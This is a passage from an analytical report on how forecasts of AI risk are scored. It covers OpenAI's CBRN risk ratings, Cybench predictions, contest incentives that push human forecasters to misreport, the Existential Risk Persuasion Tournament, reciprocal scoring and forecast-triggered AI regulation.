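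In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in the biological and chemical category. It did the same for GPT-5. The survey's organisers resolved the CBRN question Yes.

The published explanation returns to the old framework, under which a model was High if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a CBRN threat. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2, a later model, seemed to have met the second condition.

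Yes is a defensible ruling, but not the only reasonable one. Both frameworks are about models that help people with little expertise, and a dangerous biological capability is surely part of what respondents thought they were forecasting. But the question was whether OpenAI would report a model "as having" a High score on CBRN, and by July OpenAI no longer had a category of that name.

Metaculus asked the same question in *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), which was due to resolve on 1 January 2026. In July 2025, the question had nine forecasters and a community forecast of 40%. The forecast was also 40% in November, months after the ChatGPT agent decision, on the page for Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. In July 2026, Metaculus still showed no resolution, and the forecast had dropped to 10%. A forecaster at 10% would get a Brier penalty of 0.81 if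 Metaculus followed the survey's ruling and 0.01 if it ruled No.

So few people took part that the forecasts deserve little weight. The forecast for persuasion was 52% in November 2025, seven months after OpenAI had stopped rating it, so some of the forecasters had probably stopped paying attention. But the lack of a ruling is a problem however many people take part, because a forecaster who entered the same number in both places is penalized in only one.

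Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of resolving the questions and chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, as he explains in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Three of his colleagues competed under their own names and finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Nothing suggests that he favoured them, and the staff did particularly well on Cybench, a question about a published test score. Still, it would be better for someone with no colleagues in the contest to resolve a question as open to interpretation as the CBRN one.

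### High as a precaution

In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI said it had decided to "treat" the launch as High, but did not say that the model had crossed the High threshold. The company said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the same account to Fortune (2025). Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, called it the first model "we classified" as High, in a post that *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reproduces. Someone who read only his post might have thought that the company had made a firm finding.

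Anthropic had done something similar in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards although it had not established that the model needed them. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that Google DeepMind also put extra protections on a model in 2025.

As safety policy, this is sensible. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for not waiting for proof. For the forecaster, though, the question has changed. She now has to predict what the company will decide, and the capability is only part of that:

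P(High reported) = P(crossed) × P(reported if crossed) + P(not crossed) × P(reported if not crossed)

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that a model will really cross the threshold. She expects the company to report High 90% of the time if it does, and 20% of the time if it doesn't, as a precaution. Her forecast that the company will report High should be 0.135 + 0.17, or about 30%. Another forecaster puts the chance of a real crossing at 33%, also expects the company to report 90% of real crossings, and thinks it will never report High without proof. His forecast is also about 30%.

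The two forecasters disagree by a factor of two about the danger, but they will always get identical scores on questions like this one. If the company does report High, she should conclude that there is a 44% chance the model has crossed the threshold (0.135/0.305), while he will be certain of it. A proper score gives both of them a reason to report their honest probability of the announcement, but no reason to reveal what they think about the capability, because the question is only about the announcement.

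Many respondents evidently considered how OpenAI would behave. Epoch AI read the explanations some of them gave and found that they had overrated the company's incentive to underreport rising risk. They had considered that OpenAI might hide crossing the High threshold, but the company reported High before it had proof of crossing it.

### Questions that can survive a new framework

Annulling a doubtful question looks like the neutral choice, but it can change which forecast is best. Imagine that respondents expect the organisers to annul the CBRN question if OpenAI's High rating is only precautionary, and that half of all High ratings would be. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of a High rating will then be scored on only half of those cases, but on every No. Her best report is

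0.15/(0.15 + 0.70) = 18%

This is the outcome-weighting formula again, with a weight of one half on Yes. Annulment is harmless only if questions that would have resolved Yes are as likely to be annulled as those that would have resolved No. That condition holds when a company rewrites its framework on a fixed schedule, but not when it does so because its models are getting close to a threshold.

It would be better for the organisers to decide in advance how a new framework would affect the question. They could save the wording of the threshold on the day the survey opens and name a panel to judge against it, whatever the company does later. They would also have to name the company, because a model could reach one company's level without reaching another's. *AI and Biological Risk* explains that OpenAI's biological levels are High and Critical, while Anthropic's are CBRN-3 and CBRN-4.

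The organisers should also distinguish safeguards applied as a precaution from evidence that the model meets the definition. They could ask for two probabilities, one that the company will apply High safeguards for any reason, and one that a named outside evaluator will find that the model meets the definition. Suppose two forecasters both give 30% for the safeguards, so they would tie on that question alone, but one gives 3% for the finding and the other gives 27%. If the company applies the safeguards and the evaluator does not find that the model meets the definition, their total Brier scores are 0.491 and 0.563 respectively. If the company applies the safeguards and the evaluator finds that the model does meet it, the scores are 1.431 and 1.023.

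The second question is expensive to answer because somebody has to run the evaluation, and the result may be inconclusive. Forecasters should therefore be able to assign a probability to "inconclusive" as a separate answer. They would probably give it a high probability for biology, where nobody can run the final experiment.

### Cybench: a test score instead of a verdict

Questions about test scores avoid some of these arguments. For Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, the survey asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would achieve by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%, the largest miss among the survey's five test-score questions.

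The forecasts missed partly because respondents were given too low a baseline. The organisers told them that the best score so far was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which from 45% would have given 72%. Many respondents also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, so even this forecast was partly about what companies would choose to publish.

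A threshold-weighted score needs a probability for each threshold, so 62% alone isn't enough to calculate one. Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and on Cybench 70% of the 130 valid ranges contained it. The table therefore uses two invented forecasters, both with a median of 62% and a normal distribution. The narrow one has an 80% range of 49% to 75%, which misses the outcome, and the wide one has an 80% range of 39% to 85%, which contains it. The thresholds of 80% and 90% get four times the weight of the others.

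| Best score above | Happened? | Weight | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 1 | 88% | 75% |
| 60% | Yes | 1 | 58% | 54% |
| 70% | Yes | 1 | 21% | 33% |
| 80% | Yes | 4 | 4% | 16% |
| 90% | No | 4 | 0% | 6% |
| Weighted penalty | | | 4.50 | 3.56 |

The wide forecaster does better because he gave more probability to surprising results. Someone who was certain of exactly 62% would have a penalty of 5. But a wider forecast isn't always better. If the best score had been 55%, the narrow forecaster would have had the lower penalty, 0.40 compared with 0.58.

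Most of each penalty comes from the 80% threshold, which the outcome only just passed. The 82% was Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks. Anthropic had not reproduced the fortieth task. If the model had attempted that task and failed, its score would have been exactly 80%, which would not have passed the threshold. The narrow forecaster would then have led by 0.82 to 0.84. The organisers could reduce this sensitivity by using many closely spaced thresholds, or the weighted CRPS, so that a small change in the outcome changes the penalty only slightly.

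The tests used to score forecasts can also change. The makers of OSWorld, a test of computer use that the survey also covered, changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The final result for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, used only five of its seven tasks. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems on two versions of a widely used measure, the length of task that an AI system can complete. Systems whose task lengths differed by a factor of 2 on the old version typically differed by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Costa concludes that a forecast tied to a date is a claim about a particular version of a measurement system, so the question has to name the version.

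The 80% ranges help show whether respondents were too sure of themselves. Across the survey's seven numerical questions, the share of ranges that contained the outcome ran from 58% for AI company revenue to 87% for a software test, and averaged 77%. That average is close to 80%, but everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so this is a test on seven events rather than several hundred.

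### How a leaderboard can reward misreporting

The survey ranked its respondents on a leaderboard, as most forecasting platforms do. Even if every question uses a proper scoring rule, the way a platform combines the scores can still give forecasters a reason to hedge. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) collected examples in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*.

Forecasters can protect their average score by skipping hard questions. If a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.09, she should expect any question with a true probability between 10% and 90% to make it worse, even if she knows that probability exactly. At 30%, her expected penalty is 0.21. All the questions in the AI 2025 survey were optional, so a leaderboard based on plain averages would have rewarded people for skipping the CBRN question. Contest organisers can fix this by giving anyone who skips a question the median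 forecast's penalty. Answering honestly is then at least as good as skipping, because a forecaster never expects another forecast to score better than the one she believes.

A worse problem affects questions that close early. Some platforms, including Good Judgment Open, averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company will report a dangerous capability within two weeks, and otherwise it will report nothing and the question will stay open for a year. If she says q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards, her expected penalty is

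0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52)q²

This is lowest when q is 74%, because the two weeks are her whole record if the report comes but only a small part of it if the report doesn't. If the days after an early Yes are counted as days with no penalty, 10% is the best answer again.

Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. This matters for dangerous capabilities, where the reasons behind a forecast may be more useful than the number. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize attracted so few forecasts in its first round that the organisers began requiring comments. One leading forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had been commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money.

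### When only the winner gets a prize

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how a single prize can reward a dishonest forecast. One forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely, and another thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports a probability above 90% while the other stays honest, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

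The same reasoning can suppress a warning. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance, and whose only rival reports 20%, should report less than 20% so that she wins in the 70% of cases where nothing happens. In a large crowd, the reasoning can have the opposite effect. If 421 people all believe that a catastrophe has a 2% chance and report that, they tie, and each has a 0.24% chance of the prize. Anyone who reports 3% instead will win alone if the catastrophe happens, which raises their chance of the prize to 2%. Readers can't correct for these distortions without knowing what each forecaster expected the others to report.

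People do this in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, on the data science platform Kaggle, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that having many questions doesn't always solve the problem. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows whether each event's probability is 10% or 90%, while the others know nothing and say 50%. She is so far ahead that she can lose only through bad luck, and she can protect her lead by moving her forecasts halfway towards theirs, saying 70% where she believes 90%. This lowers her expected score but makes it less variable.

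Hedging gains the forecaster very little, however. With 32 questions, she loses about 1 time in 1,200 if she is honest and about 1 time in 180,000 if she hedges. If she cared at all about her reputation for accuracy, she would probably not hedge. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will stay roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and about the outcomes. A more serious danger for AI contests is the older problem that an extreme forecast is the best hope of winning when there are few questions and many entrants.

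### Prizes that keep forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance of the prize is

(1/n) × (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

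A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she can improve her chance of winning only by lowering her own expected Brier score, which she does by reporting the probability she believes. If two people had said 30% and 60% on the CBRN question, which resolved Yes, their chances of winning would have been 33.5% and 66.5%. When there are several questions, the organisers average each forecaster's chances across them.

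With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can be more than 2/n. Among 421 entrants, a forecaster with a perfect record against rivals who average 0.25 would have a 0.30% chance, compared with 0.24% for a ticket drawn at random. The method encourages honest forecasts, but skill has little effect on who wins.

A second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This design would have been useless for the three resolved risk-level questions because, with 421 entrants, three different people would almost always have won the lotteries and the tie would have been broken at random. The design also guarantees honest forecasts only if forecasters treat the questions as independent, but a single new model can raise several risk levels at once.

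Both designs need a score with a limited range, which rules out the ordinary logarithmic score. A version with a floor of 0.1% would work if the organisers divided the penalties by 6.9.

For a small number of questions about dangerous capabilities, it is probably better to pay every forecaster according to a proper score than to award a prize to one winner. If each forecaster received $10 per question minus $10 times their Brier score, paying all 421 respondents for the three resolved questions would have cost at most $12,630. But each forecaster would have little at stake, since someone who believed 2% and reported 10% would expect to lose about 6 cents. Larger payments to a smaller panel would give its members more reason to be careful, though they would attract less publicity than one big prize.

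## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: judging forecasts that may never resolve

The questions about OpenAI's ratings became hard to score when the company changed its definitions. Forecasts of human extinction have a different problem, since nobody would be left to score them if it happened. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier contests on short-term questions, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions, some of which won't resolve for decades.

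Experts and superforecasters disagreed about long-run risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Participants could earn money by persuading each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

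The organisers also hoped that track records would help to show whom to believe. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. According to its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best and worst groups of participants, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at the 3rd percentile.

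Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Low forecasts of rare events score better than higher ones until one of the events occurs, so results from 38 questions over three years may overstate the skill of anyone who expects little change.

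Expressing scores in standard deviations can also reward forecasters for reporting a lower probability than they believe. This can happen when an evaluator divides each question's Brier scores by their spread among the forecasters, calculated after the outcome is known. If the forecasts cluster around 10%, the scores vary about nine times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore gives a Yes only one ninth of the weight of a No, and someone who believes 10% gets the best expected score by reporting about 1.2%. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the divisor for each question in advance.

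### The Olympiad gold medal

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to four outcomes that occurred, and the logarithmic penalty for that probability. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the reading of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Penalty, superforecasters | Penalty, experts |
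|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.60 | 1.55 |

The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. If we treat this as a yes/no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.977², or 0.955, and the experts' is 0.914², or 0.835. The gap in logarithmic score is ln(8.6/2.3), or 1.32. (The original question asked for a year, so a full score would use the probabilities for every date up to the cut-off, as with the flood forecasts.)

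A gap of 1.32 means that the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give the experts' forecast a 79% chance of being the right one, which makes the result useful evidence but far from proof. If AI had not won gold by then, the superforecasters would have outscored the experts by only 0.067, so it would take about 20 similar questions resolving No to cancel the experts' lead.

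The result can't show that 2.3% was the wrong probability, either. Events with that probability happen about once in 43 times, and this one attracted attention because it happened. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the experts gave the combination of all four 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The outcomes almost certainly weren't independent, since faster progress in language models would have made all four more likely.

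The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI, a pattern that the Olympiad result alone doesn't show.

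### Whose long-run forecasts to trust

The most accurate forecasters on short-run questions did not share a view of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed, that would have been a reason to take their view more seriously.

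Thirty-eight questions may have been enough to reveal a real relationship between skill and risk estimates, although Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that sufficiently reliable scores may take 100 or more. Suppose that with 100 questions, 80% of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. The standard formula for shorter tests then puts the share due to skill at 60% for 38 questions and 14% for four. If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.3, and all 169 participants had scores, the 38 questions would detect it about 86% of the time, and the four AI outcomes alone about 30% of the time.

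So the result is fair evidence against a moderate link between general short-run skill and views on risk. It is much weaker evidence about skill at forecasting AI, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects. These calculations are also optimistic, since they treat each question as a separate test.

Even a strong correlation between short-term accuracy and extinction estimates would have been hard to interpret. Forecasters who expect little change score well over periods when little happens, and they probably also give low estimates of extinction. Their success over three years wouldn't show that they were right about the rest of the century.

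The participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. People who make the same short-run forecasts get the same scores, so those scores can't show which of them is right about 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a follow-up study to find questions on which the two sides did differ. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. They searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Using short-run questions this way seems better than using them to test general accuracy, though it depends on people correctly predicting what would change their minds.

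One of the tournament's 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The experts' logarithmic score on this question would be 2.2 better than the superforecasters' if he does and 0.08 worse if he doesn't.

### Nobody collects a penalty after extinction

A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster expects to receive it whatever happens. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an employee estimating the chance that her firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm pays her only after the quarter ends, she does best by reporting zero, because she will be paid only if the firm survives.

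Extinction has the same effect on a forecaster who cares only about the prize. A Yes has a weight of zero in the outcome-weighting formula, so her best report is 0% unless she is certain of extinction. Judging forecasters only after disasters has the opposite effect, pushing every report towards 100%.

A catastrophe that most people survive can also distort forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance of one is 10% but expects to care only half as much about her score afterwards, she does best by reporting 5.3%. Participants may well answer honestly out of curiosity or a sense of duty, but the scoring rule gives them no incentive to do so.

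### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Organisers can score forecasters without waiting for the event. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing accurate forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. Organisers can then pay the prizes within days, even for a question about the next century.

Their argument that this encourages honest work starts with an example in which three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next 100 years. A careless answer is zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious research gives 500 million. The three win a prize only if all their answers match. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize.

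If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the research, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer, the only stable outcome is 500 million. The second assumption is doubtful for extinction risk, because experts and superforecasters in the tournament studied the same questions for months and still disagreed.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model, in which a forecaster loses satisfaction when her report f is far from the truth θ or from the average report f̄:

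α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + cost of effort

Here α is how much she cares about accuracy and π is how much the prize makes her care about agreement. They assume that she relies only on her own evidence, so her best estimate of the truth is also her best estimate of the others' average, and she reports it.

That changes if everyone starts from a published estimate m. Suppose her private evidence points to s and deserves a weight k, so that she believes m + k(s − m). She knows the others haven't seen her evidence, so she expects their average to be closer to m than her own belief is. If everyone moves a fraction b of the way from m towards their private evidence, her best fraction is k(α + πb)/(α + π). In equilibrium this must equal b, which gives

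b = kα/(α + π(1 − k))

For example, if the published estimate is 100 million deaths, her evidence points to 500 million, and she weights the two equally, she believes the figure is 300 million.

| What she cares about | Her best report |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 300 million |
| Accuracy and agreement equally | 233 million |
| Agreement nine times as much | 136 million |
| Agreement only | 100 million |

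A bigger prize may make people work harder, but here it also makes them conform more. Lehmann describes the same weakness in a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by writing just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that at least one finds it is 99.5%. But that person also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median, which is much harder on a subject where few people change their minds.

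### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people who forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, where lower is better. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both were more accurate than the control group.

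This shows that people will make an effort to predict a panel they respect. Lehmann points out that it isn't a full test of two groups predicting each other, because the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing to predict the real outcomes. This kept their forecasts tied to real outcomes, which would not be the case for two groups forecasting extinction.

Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse when the researchers compared full sets of five percentiles (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03), but that measure is improper, so the result doesn't show how good the ranges were. The measure adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, which favours ranges that are too narrow. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and the temperature is 75. Her total is 1,125, while someone who entered 80 five times would get 125, which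 is a better score.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83), but their agreement is not evidence that they were right. Their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

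Nineteen participants later completed an anonymous survey. Seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by 15% on average. This hedging was modest, but the participants were chosen for their accuracy, and it would matter more if their forecasts left out information about a rare disaster.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding answers that nobody can check and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak. Reciprocal scoring was among the more promising methods. He also describes an experiment on low-probability events in which scoring people against a combination of other forecasts worked about as well as the Brier score. The outcomes in that experiment could be checked, so it doesn't show what happens when everyone shares the same mistake.

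The tournament participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood the subject better, or people whose views are close to the majority's may find it easier to guess what the majority thinks. The reciprocal scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a "silver standard" and recommend treating them with caution. For each question that is slow to resolve, they would also ask people to predict the other team's forecast, which gives quick feedback while the original question stays open. This seems sensible, provided the organisers keep asking for each person's own probability and store it for later scoring.

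### A survey that asked for votes and reported probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One of its early questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), the question had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030.

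An option's expected share of the vote is different from its probability of winning. One respondent might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "slow". Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, although the first is sure that "rapid" will lose the vote and the second gives it a 23% chance of winning.

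*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, sets out this objection. The survey's first critic had raised it earlier, and had also objected that respondents were choosing the scenario that best matched reality, which might not match it closely. The Institute accepted both criticisms and now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

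An organiser can score predicted vote shares properly, for instance by squared error. But this rewards forecasters for knowing what the panel will think in 2030, so a reader who wants to know the probability of rapid progress needs a different question.

### LEAP's catastrophe forecasts

LEAP asked more directly about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause one. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

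| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. At most one of the two scenarios will happen, so at least half of these forecasts will never be scored.

The 2030 forecasts will provide very little evidence even when they resolve. If no catastrophe happens, someone who said 0.08% will have a logarithmic score only 0.009 higher than someone who said 1%, because the outcome was less than 1% more probable under the lower forecast.

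The panel also estimated the probability of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters both think that if it happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. These forecasts should produce useful scores much sooner, but someone good at forecasting accidents of that size may not be good at forecasting the deaths of hundreds of millions.

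### Should such probabilities guide policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on such forecasts. Governments have to justify costly policies to people who disagree with them, so a probability needs some basis that a sceptic could accept. Insurers can use records of past car accidents. Astronomers can combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones happen. For extinction caused by AI, there are no comparable cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement.

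Those judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the same kind of speculation other people engage in, with no quantitative models behind it.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people worried about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. About 42% of the tournament's experts, and 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with extinction risks. The way a question is asked can matter even more. When the Institute surveyed the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower if they answered in odds instead of percentages.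 Experts and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but the size of the effect is alarming.

They also argue that no score can identify a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows every event's true probability and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

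These numbers are so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores comes from the questions. If they answered the same questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 110,000 questions with the logarithmic score and 80,000 with the Brier score. If the organisers asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, the test would need about 1,100 and 800 questions, respectively.

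Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone forecasts a 1% chance for each of 300 independent events, and the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. So scores can expose exaggerated risks when there are enough similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for extinction because it has no similar cases.

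They also say that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score so severely penalizes forecasts that are too low. That isn't quite right. If she gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million, she should report the average, about 0.5%. This is far above the lower figure, but she isn't hedging, because it is the probability she actually believes.

Forecasters reply that governments can't avoid estimating the risk. An official who calls it "negligible" is also making a forecast, and readers will interpret that word differently. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim that is hard to defend without some view of how large the risk is and what affects it.

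Defenders of forecasting also value changes in a forecast over time. Metaculus's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while some journalists were still writing that Russia wouldn't invade. This example supports forecasting wars, but that forecast resolved within months. If an extinction forecast rises from 2% to 4%, nobody can check whether the change was justified.

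The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, where a forecaster can build a relevant record. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. They advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on exact probabilities, much as defence planners prepare for attacks they consider unlikely.

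How precise a forecast needs to be depends on how high the probability must be to justify acting. If a minor precaution is worth taking above 0.1%, either the median superforecaster's 0.38% or the median AI expert's 3% would justify it. If a burdensome restriction is worth taking only above 1%, the experts' estimate would justify it but the superforecasters' would not, and the 38 resolved questions give a government little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

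## A 2026 proposal to regulate AI by forecast: scoring forecasts that change what happens

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that forecasts of disaster should directly restrict what AI companies may do. A government agency or an outside body would run a set of forecasting models with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each model would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. A high estimate would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause in development and a human audit. The pause would end once the estimated risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

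His main argument is that many existing proposals restrict a system only after it has shown a dangerous capability, and by then it may already be dangerous because of some ability that nobody measured.

Abaluck leaves the trigger level for later work, but says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action. By the formula for the action threshold, waiting until the chance reaches 10% makes sense only if extinction is no more than nine times as bad as a needless pause.

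He accepts that AI models can't yet do this job alone. In his analysis of ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, the best models of 2025–26 did about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. Under his proposal, superforecasters would therefore supplement the models until the models catch up.

Every forecast question would have five parts, as in Abaluck's example:

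| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it |

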